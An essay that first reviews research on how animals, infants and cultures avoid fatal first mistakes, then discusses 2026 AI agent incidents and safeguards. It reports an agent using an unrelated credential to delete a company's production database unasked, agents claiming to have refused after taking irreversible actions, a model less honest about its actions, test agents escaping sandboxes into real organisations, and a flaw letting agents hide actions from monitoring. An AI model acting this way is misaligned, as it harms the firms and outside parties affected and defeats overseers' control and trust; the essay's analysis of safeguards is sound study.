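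## How humans and animals avoid fatal mistakes they have never made

People and animals avoid many falls, poisons and predators that would kill them on the first encounter. *Ecological analysis of Pavlovian fear conditioning in rats* points out that an animal that needed repeated injuries to learn about each danger would soon die in the wild. Animals are helped by inherited biases, the example of others, and practice in which failures do little harm. People also have customs from earlier generations. Some of this help may exist only because ancestors or neighbours made the fatal mistakes, so these cases may not prove that a trial-and-error learner can become competent without fatal errors.

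### Inherited biases about danger

In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweet water from a spout that set off a light and a noise whenever they drank. The researchers then gave some of the rats electric shocks and made others ill, for example with X-rays. Later they tested the rats' response to the sweet taste separately from their response to the light and noise. Rats that had been shocked avoided water that came with the light and noise but not sweet water, and rats that had been ill did the opposite.

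Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper, so his group repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shocks made the rats avoid pellets of a particular size, and illness made them avoid a particular taste. Later research added some important controls that the original experiment lacked. Michael Domjan and a colleague found a similar bias in one-day-old rats, which were very unlikely to have learned it from eating.

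*Another Example of Conditioned Taste Aversion* lists two more features that help an animal survive poisons. A rat can learn to avoid a taste after a single illness, even if the illness begins long after the meal.

A rat can learn to avoid poisoned bait only if it survives the first dose. Rats are wary of new foods and rarely eat enough poisoned bait to kill them, according to *Impact of the Aversive Effects of Drugs on Their Use and Abuse*. In an early study, rats that had eaten poisoned bait refused it afterwards but readily ate the same poison in a different bait. They had associated their illness with the food, which was harmless. Inherited wariness limited how much they ate at first, and an inherited bias toward linking illness with food then led them to avoid roughly the right thing.

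People can also develop an aversion to a food that probably did not make them ill. The psychologist Martin Seligman became ill one night after eating steak with béarnaise sauce, and could no longer stand the sauce. *Classical Conditioning* recounts that the aversion persisted even after he learned that flu was the likelier cause.

Some animals also avoid cliffs without practice. In 1960 Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk described the "visual cliff", a sheet of glass over a drop, which lets an animal see the drop without risk of falling. Chicks and goats need no experience to avoid the deep side. According to *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, Gibson and Walk concluded that human infants also avoid drops as soon as they can be tested. But infants could take this test only once they could crawl, and later experiments found that practice mattered. *Specificity of Learning*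 (Adolph, 2000) reports that, among infants about eight months old, 35% of those who had been crawling for 11 days avoided the drop, compared with 65% of those who had been crawling for 41 days. The infant results are therefore not good evidence for inherited caution at a drop, unlike those from chicks and goats.

### Fear learned by watching

In 1990 Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed rhesus monkeys edited videos of other monkeys. In one version, the monkey on screen reacted with fear to a toy snake and calmly to artificial flowers. In the other, it seemed to fear the flowers and stay calm with the snake. Monkeys that watched the first version became afraid of snakes, while those that watched the second became afraid of neither snakes nor flowers. Monkeys learned equally quickly from either picture when the reward was food, so the second group hadn't simply overlooked the flowers.

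A monkey can therefore learn to fear snakes without being bitten, but it seems to need an inherited readiness as well as a frightened companion. In another of Mineka and Cook's experiments, monkeys that had first watched a companion behave calmly with a snake acquired little or no fear when they later watched a frightened companion, according to *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations*. The calm companion's example would have misled the others and made them less safe if that companion had merely been lucky.

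A well-known experiment suggested that human infants also take warnings from others. Twelve-month-olds faced a visual cliff, an apparent drop of 30 cm covered with glass, while their mothers stood on the far side. 74% of the infants crossed when their mothers looked happy, and none crossed when their mothers looked fearful. However, *Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016) points out that 11 of the 17 infants with fearful-looking mothers moved out over the glass before turning back, and would have fallen without it.

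Karasik and colleagues used a real drop of adjustable height, with an experimenter ready to catch the infants. Mothers called, gestured and made faces to urge their children either to come or to stay. Infants with months of practice at crawling or walking followed this advice mainly when they could not tell whether the drop was safe. New walkers, who were in the most danger, followed it inconsistently, and only at extreme drops. In an earlier test on a 50° slope, new walkers had walked over the edge in 75% of trials when their mothers encouraged them, and in more than half when their mothers told them to stop.

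### Thousands of harmless falls

Toddlers can learn to walk by trial and error because most of their errors do little harm. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012) observed infants aged 12 to 19 months during free play. On average, the infants took 2,368 steps and fell 17 times an hour, or once every 139 steps.

New walkers fall about twice as often as experienced crawlers of the same age, 32 times an hour compared with 17, but they also travel three times as far (Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda, 2014, *The Costs and Benefits of Development*). So they fall once every 9 metres, while crawlers fall once every 6. Falls are still a leading cause of injury and death in toddlers.

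Adolph tested whether caution carries over from one posture to another. She placed 19 nine-month-olds at the edge of a gap 76 cm deep and up to 90 cm wide, with a toy on the other side and an experimenter close enough to catch them. On average, the infants had 104 days of experience sitting but only 45 crawling. When sitting, they reached across gaps they could manage, usually refused wider ones, and fell in 19% of trials with risky gaps. When crawling, they fell in 61% of those trials, and six infants attempted every gap.

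The falls did not make them more careful during the test. After an infant fell into a gap of a new width, the experimenter offered the same gap again, and the infant tried to cross it in 88% of these trials. The infants were probably not relying on the experimenter to catch them, because they avoided risky gaps when sitting, with the experimenter just as close, and because infants in a longer study with slopes became more cautious over time.

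That longer study followed infants as they learned first to crawl and then to walk. New crawlers plunged headfirst down slopes too steep for them, but within weeks they learned to avoid such slopes or slide down them. When the same infants began to walk, they tried to walk down the slopes they had recently avoided. Relearning caution took them just as long as learning it the first time. Kretch and Adolph (2012), in *Cliff or Step?*, found a similar pattern at a sheer drop. Twelve-month-olds with months of crawling practice could tell safe drops from risky ones to within a centimetre, while new walkers of the same age stepped off a 90 cm cliff in half the trials.

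Adolph proposes that infants learn how far they can sway before their muscles can no longer pull them back. A sitting infant sways around the hips, a crawling infant around the wrists and a walking infant around the ankles, so infants have to practice each posture separately. They appear to learn these limits mostly by keeping their balance rather than by falling. An earlier study found no link between how often infants had fallen and whether they avoided the visual cliff.

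Even the practised infants could judge whether they were likely to fall, but not how badly a fall would hurt them. Jarrett (2013), in *Toddlers are afraid of falling but not of heights*, describes another experiment by Kretch and Adolph, in which infants aged 11 to 14 months avoided narrow bridges but ignored the depth of the drop.

### Customs that work without an explanation

Reef fish in Fiji can carry ciguatera, a toxin that causes weeks of illness and occasionally death. It can also harm a fetus or pass into breast milk. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, interviewed people in three villages on Yasawa Island, where pregnant and breastfeeding women avoid certain foods by custom. From a list of 17 foods, more than 87% of women named the same five as forbidden during pregnancy: rock cod, barracuda, moray eel, shark and sea turtle. These were the foods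 the researchers had included because they can be toxic.

Henrich and Henrich then used women's recollections of 269 pregnancies to estimate how often the women had suffered fish poisoning. The rate was 7.0% a year when women were neither pregnant nor breastfeeding, 4.8% in the last 28 weeks of pregnancy and 2.7% during breastfeeding. Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that something other than the taboos may have caused the difference. A loss of appetite is an unlikely explanation, though, because breastfeeding women needed more food and often craved fish.

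Fewer than 5% of the women said they had learned any of these taboos from their own experience, and all of those had also learned from other people. Most of the women named a mother, grandmother or mother-in-law as a source. Many also named village elders or "wise women", whom others respected for their age and their knowledge of medicinal plants. Henrich and Henrich argue that copying successful and knowledgeable people lets useful customs spread and survive, even if nobody knows why they work.

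The same process preserves useless customs. About a fifth of the women avoided pork, and some avoided freshwater eels, which are harmless but resemble moray eels. Taboos elsewhere can do harm. In Indonesia's Komodo District, mothers keep fish from small children because they believe it causes allergies or stomach upsets, according to *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children*. In a South African study, *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences*, pregnant women avoided foods such as potatoes and peaches, although no one has shown that these foods cause the harms the women feared.

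Joseph Henrich's other well-known example is cassava, a root that in some varieties contains dangerous amounts of cyanide. The Tukanoan people of the Amazon scrape, grate, soak and boil it, then let it stand for two days. Women spend about a quarter of their day on this work. According to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, Henrich thinks the Tukanoans do this because they always have. Few of them have seen cyanide poisoning, because nobody departs from the custom. Henrich argues that they would also struggle to connect cassava with an illness that takes years to develop, so they have to trust the tradition.

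Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the Tukanoans need so much trust. The laborious early steps remove most of the cyanide, and with it the bitterness and the risk of immediate sickness, so anyone can tell that these steps work. Only the final wait has no obvious effect on health. Mercier and Morin asked Darna Dufour, who had measured the cyanide at each stage, whether the wait changed anything else. She replied that it gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that the Tukanoans prefer. They may prefer these because their bread has always been made that way, and Mercier and Morin suggest testing this by giving people from other cultures bread made with and without the wait.

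A reader of their article replied with a case from *Factfulness*, a book by the Swedish doctor Hans Rosling. In 1981, after a terrible harvest in Mozambique, hungry farmers sold their processed cassava and ate unprocessed roots straight from the fields, and some became paralysed. Everyone knew that cassava needed three days of processing, but nobody had heard of anyone being harmed by skipping it. Mercier answered that this was a different population and apparently a sudden poisoning, so it reveals little about the Tukanoans' final step. The case does show that people may abandon a protective custom when following it becomes difficult, especially if they have never seen what it prevents.

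### Missing fear and excessive caution

Inherited caution can fail when a danger is new. Animals on remote islands often have little fear of predators that their ancestors never met. In the Galápagos in 1835, Charles Darwin got so close to a hawk that he pushed it off a branch with the muzzle of his gun. The brown tree snake reached the Pacific island of Guam after the Second World War, probably in military cargo, and wiped out most of the native forest birds within a few decades. The birds' lack of fear was probably not the only reason, because the snakes also ate eggs and chicks.

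Learners can also become too cautious. Mark Twain observed that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001) named this the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They suggest it may explain why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a person or learning algorithm that repeats what seems good and avoids what seems bad will correct its overestimates but not its underestimates.

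Suppose an activity earns an average of 1 point per try, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and avoiding it earns 0. Each learner tries it once and gives it up forever if the result is below zero. About 31% will give it up, believing on average that it is worth −1.3. If the others keep going until they learn the true value, the average belief among all learners will be about 0.3 instead of 1. If the activity were worth −1 on average, 31% of learners would get a first result above zero, but they would try again and discover their mistake.

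Whether this much caution is sensible depends on how much harm a failure does and what the learner gives up by avoiding the risk. A rat with plenty of other food loses little by avoiding a harmless bait forever, while a second dose of poison might kill it. An infant who gave up walking after one bad fall would lose far more. Infants try again almost at once, which helps them learn to walk but is dangerous when the next fall is down a staircase.

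### Who made the fatal mistakes?

One interpretation is that individuals can become competent without fatal experience. The infants are the best evidence for this. They learn the limits of their balance from swaying and minor falls, and those limits are the same at the edge of a cliff. Cassava's bitterness and a rat's brief illness are also mild warnings of a serious danger. In such cases, a learner can discover the danger without anyone dying.

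The other interpretation is that the fatal trials still happened, but to ancestors and neighbours. Cook and Mineka's videos revealed a bias in the monkeys but not where it came from. The usual explanation is that monkeys that were slow to fear snakes left fewer descendants. Nobody can observe those deaths, but the island animals support the explanation because they lack fear of predators that were absent from their islands.

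Failed trials with toxic fish still happen in Fiji, where 58% of adults in Henrich and Henrich's sample had suffered fish poisoning at least once. Among women who are neither pregnant nor breastfeeding, there are about seven poisonings a year for every hundred women. Villagers therefore see the danger regularly, although nobody has established that the taboos began with such cases. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* describes European explorers who lacked local knowledge and starved in places full of food. Henrich chose these stories to support his argument, but they suggest that intelligence is a poor substitute for what earlier generations have learned.

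Animals can inherit caution about fatal dangers because natural selection spreads the trials across a population. If one goat in a hundred lacks caution and falls to its death from a cliff, the herd loses only 1% of its members, and the next generation inherits slightly more caution. This process requires many individuals, many generations, a danger that stays the same, and no single mistake that can destroy the whole group.

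Most of the evidence favours the view that others had the fatal experience, though the infants are a partial exception. Even they practise with adults who catch them and keep them away from stairs, and they judge unfamiliar dangers poorly. *Infant Drowning Prevention* notes that infants learn to move around before they learn where it is safe, and a baby who can crawl may not realise that water won't support it. A learner that avoided a deadly danger new to it, its ancestors and its teachers, with no milder form to learn from, would be stronger evidence for individual competence, but none of these experiments includes such a case.

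## Software agents: can their trials be kept from doing lasting harm?

Software agents are programs in which a language model carries out tasks with other software, such as editing files, sending messages and managing servers. Developers can run an agent on a copy of a computer system, cut that copy off from the outside world and restore it after a mistake. Even so, agents' trials are not always as harmless as AlphaZero's games. In 2026 an agent deleted a company's live data, and models under test reached the systems of real organisations.

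An agent's mistakes are harder to stop than a chatbot's. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a filter can catch a harmful sentence but can't take back an email an agent has already sent.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live production database that these firms depended on. Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in a test environment when a login credential failed. It found another credential in an unrelated file and, though nobody had asked it to delete anything, used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.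 Crane had created that credential to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions.

The deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the deletion erased them too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

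Reports conflict on how much data PocketOS recovered. Techzine reported that the company could not fully recover the last few months. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the customer has all its data back. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and he explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Crane posted on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, and it describes the recovery as "apparently in full". Techzine's account matches the situation before Crane's post, so it is probably out of date. But the claim of a full recovery rests mainly on Railway's account, since Crane did not mention in that post whether anything was missing.

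### What undoing takes

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes:

| Class | Example | What undoing takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a file | Nothing | Act alone |
| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Writing the saved copy back | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | Creating a database table | A further step at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
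| Hard to recover | Changing access rights | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Sending a message to outsiders | Nothing helps | Never act alone |

An action is restorable only if somebody has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. PocketOS could not restore its data without Railway's help, so by this standard the deletion was hard to recover from but not irreversible.

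Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use. They judged that 203 could change something and that 115 of those had irreversible effects. These are draft judgments and may overstate how reversible the tools' effects are. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 ratings with an AI's help, Sufi kept 75 and moved 67 to a less reversible class.

Restoring an earlier state can also do damage. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, another writer then changed a different paragraph, and restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work every time. A program that removed only the agent's edit preserved that work. If the agent and the other writer had changed the same line, the program did not change the file. PocketOS probably had a similar problem, because its customers had resumed work on the three-month-old copy before the original was restored.

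The same action can also be reversible in one environment but not in another. When the researchers closed a tab with unsaved text in a simple form and then reopened it, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

### Dry runs, delayed deletion and confirmation

A *dry run* shows what a command would change without changing anything. Railway's dashboard similarly collects changes to a project so that the user can review them before they take effect.

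*Delayed deletion* hides data at once but keeps it for a set period. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to cancel a deletion, but the agent had used a different route that deleted immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that route. Crane alerted the company within ten minutes, so the delay would have saved his database. It would not help a firm that took more than 48 hours to notice the loss, such as one that lost its data at 6 p.m. on a Friday and noticed on Monday morning.

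The third safeguard is *confirmation*. Crane wants services to require an approval that the agent cannot give itself, such as a reply by text message. This takes up people's time. If p is the chance that an action is a mistake, D the damage it would do and c the cost of asking, and if the person asked always spots a mistake, then asking is worthwhile when

p × D > c

Suppose a wrong deletion takes 30 hours to repair and asking first takes one minute. The agent should then ask if the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 1,800. If delayed deletion cuts the repair to ten minutes, the agent needs to ask only if that chance is above 1 in 10. An agent can therefore try much more on its own when its mistakes are easy to undo. For an action such as publishing medical records, the damage is so large that the agent should almost always ask.

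To estimate how often agents would have to ask for approval, Waghmare and Sufi applied several rules to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. In 29 of these runs, they could identify the action through which an attack on the agent had succeeded. Asking before every change would have stopped the agent at 18 of these actions. Their own rule, which also treats visiting a web page as a possible leak once the agent has read data, would have stopped it at all 29. But with that rule, only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had succeeded would have finished without a question. People who must answer questions in about 85% of tasks may start approving without reading. The recordings cannot show whether this would happen, because nobody was asked.

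### Do agents recognise what they cannot undo?

Agents would need fewer confirmations if they could tell when to stop. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether they can. In some tasks the agent can tell from the instructions and tool descriptions that it should not act, and in others it can find this out only after it has started. Some agents took irreversible actions and then claimed to have refused. A supervisor who read only the agent's final message would think nothing had happened, so supervisors need a record of the agent's actions.

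Newer models are not always better at this. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission.

Written instructions did not prevent the PocketOS deletion either. According to Crane, the agent's rules prohibited similar destructive commands unless the user asked for them. He concluded that the services an agent uses must enforce such limits. Barton and colleagues concluded much the same about trading agents.

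### Tests that reached real organisations

Before release, developers train and test models in *sandboxes*, computing environments they try to isolate from outside systems. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of such a test and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. In September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

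These trials had effects outside the test, unlike AlphaZero's lost games. Developers can reset a sandbox, but that does not help an organisation whose systems an agent has already entered.

Training also involves so many trials that even a tiny risk per trial adds up. If each of AlphaZero's 44 million chess training games had carried a one-in-a-million chance of outside damage, DeepMind could have expected about 44 incidents. Real escapes from a sandbox are unlikely to be independent, because every other agent in the same sandbox can use a weakness that one agent finds.

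### The pauses

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, already acknowledged that training can itself be dangerous. It requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release the model. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's Astra model might reach that level in cybersecurity.

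OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it studied smaller ones. It also expanded its monitoring, which added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

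After the September incident, OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models, and resumed it on 1 October. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks but said the decision was unrelated to any incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report.

Starting with smaller runs resembles SafeOpt's gradual widening of its safe set, and it also depends on smooth change. Behaviour may not change smoothly as models grow, because a larger model may have an ability that the smaller one lacked entirely.

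### A safety case before training

Safety cases, the structured arguments that Waymo uses for its cars, come from safety-critical industries, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using them for developing AI systems as well as deploying them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that these documents should ideally become full safety cases.

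The documents would cover how developers discourage harmful behaviour, contain the model and monitor it. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the review would work:

1. Someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the team must reply.
2. Senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
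3. Training stops automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time.
4. If a new flaw could invalidate the argument, the company has a plan ready to pause every affected run.
5. After a serious incident, the company investigates and publishes its findings.

This would make developers state in advance why they expect a run to be safe, so an incident could prove them wrong. But the people with a veto work for a company that loses time whenever they use it. The argument must also cover abilities the model will gain only during training. OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make such arguments as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines also don't cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes, so they would not have applied to the PocketOS agent. Mowshowitz doubts that the plan is enough, but thinks it would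 be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI carried it out fully.

### Does better containment make trials free again?

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its sandboxes, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Before training resumed in October, these teams found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. If the sandboxes hold, a failure inside them again does little lasting harm, much like a lost game, and each repair protects all later runs.

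But the agents improve too. If 1,000 escape attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 0.3% by the formula from the driving tests, and that limit applies only to agents like those that tried. A model may leave training more capable than the ones that tested its sandbox. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by recommending tests with versions of the model saved during training. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI has also found that models become harder to monitor as their abilities grow. In October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

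Isolation also makes practice less realistic, so the sim-to-real gap appears here too. An agent that trains only on copies of websites may first encounter real ones after release, when its mistakes can affect other people.

OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone. Its extra monitoring and pauses remove some of the danger of irreversible harm, but they take computing and time. A company can accept this, but it may be reluctant to if its rivals don't. OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. In a proposal that InfoCom reported on 1 December, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared standards but left open who would enforce them. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models crossed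 set capability thresholds.

Measurement could partly settle the dispute. Laboratories could publish the number of escapes and near misses per million trials and let outsiders check the figures. If the rate fell over several generations of more capable models, containment would be keeping up. A falling rate would still not answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who fear a single escape by a system that nobody could then stop.

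## Do costly, irreversible experiments limit what trial-and-error learners can achieve?

Dangerous trials could limit a learner in two ways. They could cause a *delay*, so that the learner takes longer to reach a given level of competence, or impose a *cap*, a level that the learner never passes however long it continues. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 caused a delay. SafeOpt hits a cap when unsafe settings separate the best setting from the ones it can safely reach. The best-known arguments that real-world experiments will limit AI are mostly about delays, but a delay can become a cap under some conditions.

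### Speed limits from outside the machine

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare driverless cars with AlphaZero. Both improved through a loop in which better technology produced better data, which improved the technology further. This took hours for AlphaZero but more than two decades for driverless cars, because safety limited how much developers could expand driving in each round.

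Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar loops in many other jobs. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it by doing the work, separately in each industry or even each company. New scientific and social knowledge may require experiments on people, from drug trials to economic policies. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let developers scale up such experiments quickly, so they see "hard limits to the speed of knowledge acquisition" in these areas.

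These are limits on speed, and the essay accepts that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. It predicts a ceiling on how accurately events such as elections can be forecast, but attributes this to chance in the events themselves. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) maintains that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and would still do so if AI systems began to improve themselves.

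Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more optimistic but also expects delays. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asked what would still slow it down. He named five factors:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace;
- the need for data, which reasoning can't fully replace;
- intrinsic complexity, as in chaotic systems that nobody can predict far ahead;
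- constraints from people, such as laws and reluctance to change;
- the laws of physics.

Amodei considered only the laws of physics to be absolute limits. He expected intelligence to help get around many of the other limits over time, for example through the design of faster experiments, and predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

By 2026 he expected even shorter delays. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that once AI models had the necessary skills, transforming robotics might take "another year or two", though he still said the need for data was real. He also guessed that clinical trials would take one year once AI designed better drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replied that this guess confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A better drug is more likely to pass, but doctors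 must still recruit patients and wait for the disease to take its course.

### How much one trial can reveal

Information theory allows a rough calculation of how slowly a learner improves if disasters are rare. If a trial fails with probability p, its pass-or-fail result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. A fair coin toss carries one bit. A trial that fails once in a thousand carries about 0.011 bits, because anyone could nearly always have guessed the result. A learner therefore needs at least 88 such trials to gain one bit.

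For most practical questions, the learner needs far more trials. Suppose it wants to know whether an action fails once in 1,000 times or once in 2,000, and considers both equally likely. Each trial gives only about 0.00006 bits of information about that question, so the learner needs at least about 16,000 trials to come close to a full answer.

When one trial in a thousand fails, the failures carry about 87% of the information. A learner that wouldn't survive a failure can't use that information, so it has to learn from a long run of successes, each of which provides almost no information.

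Even so, the calculation gives only the minimum number of trials needed and doesn't limit how competent a learner can become. A learner that can run 16,000 trials a day may have its answer within days.

Most real trials also return much more than pass or fail. Teslo points out that early drug trials show how a drug behaves in the body and how the disease responds. If a measurement's useful variation has variance S and its noise has variance N, and both are normally distributed, it carries

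½ log₂(1 + S/N)

bits. With equal variances that is half a bit, more than 40 times as much as the pass-or-fail result.

Trials of drugs for osteoporosis, which weakens bones, could be smaller and shorter if they measured bone density instead of waiting for fractures. Fractures are infrequent even among high-risk patients, so late-stage trials typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Doctors can measure bone density in every patient much sooner, but the measurement helps only as far as density predicts fractures. The effort to have regulators accept it as a substitute took 12 years, which Teslo blames more on scattered data, weak funding and a slow approval process than on the science.

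Other rich measurements can likewise replace disasters as a source of learning only if they reveal what causes the disasters, as an infant's swaying reveals how close the infant is to falling. A driverless car records an enormous amount of video on every trip, but most of it shows ordinary driving.

### Experience, world models and transfer

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argue that the main limit on AI is its reliance on human data. Programs that imitate people can't get far beyond what people already know, and developers have used up most of the best data. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience. The agents' rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results,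 and the agents would plan with world models that predict the effects of their actions.

One of Silver and Sutton's examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more through practice, in a field where a failed attempt harms nobody. Silver and Sutton expect physical experience to take longer to gather. They note that a new drug will still need trials that nobody can finish overnight, and suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI's improvement of itself.

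Defenders of learned world models hope to reduce that delay by moving practice into the model, as Hafner and colleagues did with Dreamer 4. Others expect skills to carry over from games and software to the physical world. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed this possibility with Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). She suggested that ten million practice runs in video games might reduce the real examples needed to learn a job such as law from ten million to 10,000. She also doubted that reliability always requires huge amounts of practice, since a system that could notice its own errors and learn from few examples might become reliable much faster.

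Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes what a network has learned from its learning method. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero's learning method mastered both games. AI systems might therefore develop a very efficient learning method on digital tasks and then apply it to physical ones. Collecting the data need not take long, since 1,000 people recording their work for four months would produce about 300 years of experience.

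The distinction is sound and weakens the argument that every job needs millions of real trials, but it doesn't solve the problem of crashes missing from the recordings. An efficient learner can learn more from ten examples of a fatal mistake than an inefficient one can, but without any examples, neither can learn much about the mistake unless it can infer the danger from something else. Forethought also compares the future learner with people, who learn many jobs from few examples but have inherited caution and customs to help them.

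### When trials are free

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaZero, is good evidence that human knowledge doesn't limit how well a trial-and-error learner can perform. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained it entirely by self-play. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. They also trained a network of the same design to imitate expert players, which predicted human moves better, but the self-taught program became the stronger player within a day.

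This comparison held the network's design constant, so differences in design can't explain the result. It shows that a learner can surpass its human examples through trial and error. But the learner played 4.9 million games and could lose any of them without harm, so the result doesn't show how far a learner would get with 1,000 trials, or with trials it might not survive.

Mathematics has since become a second example. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best program scored about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

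The two scores are not directly comparable, because the first came from the original 50 problems and the second from a corrected set of 43, which Epoch AI published after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the correction can't explain most of the rise. If Tier 4 had the same share of errors, and the best program in 2025 had really been right about every faulty problem, its score would still have been below 50%.

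In *AI Acceleration Has Natural Speed Bumps*, Dasey expects fast progress in fields where results can be checked quickly. A program can check a formal proof at once, but researchers have to make and test a new material to learn whether it is stronger. Driverless cars took much longer to improve than mathematics programs, which fits this explanation. Developing them also required sensors, permits and vehicles, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the delay came from the difficulty of running trials.

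### Robots that run real experiments

Automated laboratories come closer to a fair test, because their trials use real chemicals and take real time. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells, using a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and reduced the cost to 40% below the previous best result.

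The laboratory tested thousands of mixtures at once, but GPT-5 had to wait for each round's results before planning the next. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the same obstacle in an imaginary robot factory. Engineers must identify, build and test improvements over several rounds, and hiring more engineers can't eliminate the time this takes. An accurate simulator could, by letting them run the tests in parallel, so Epoch AI doesn't think this is necessarily a hard limit.

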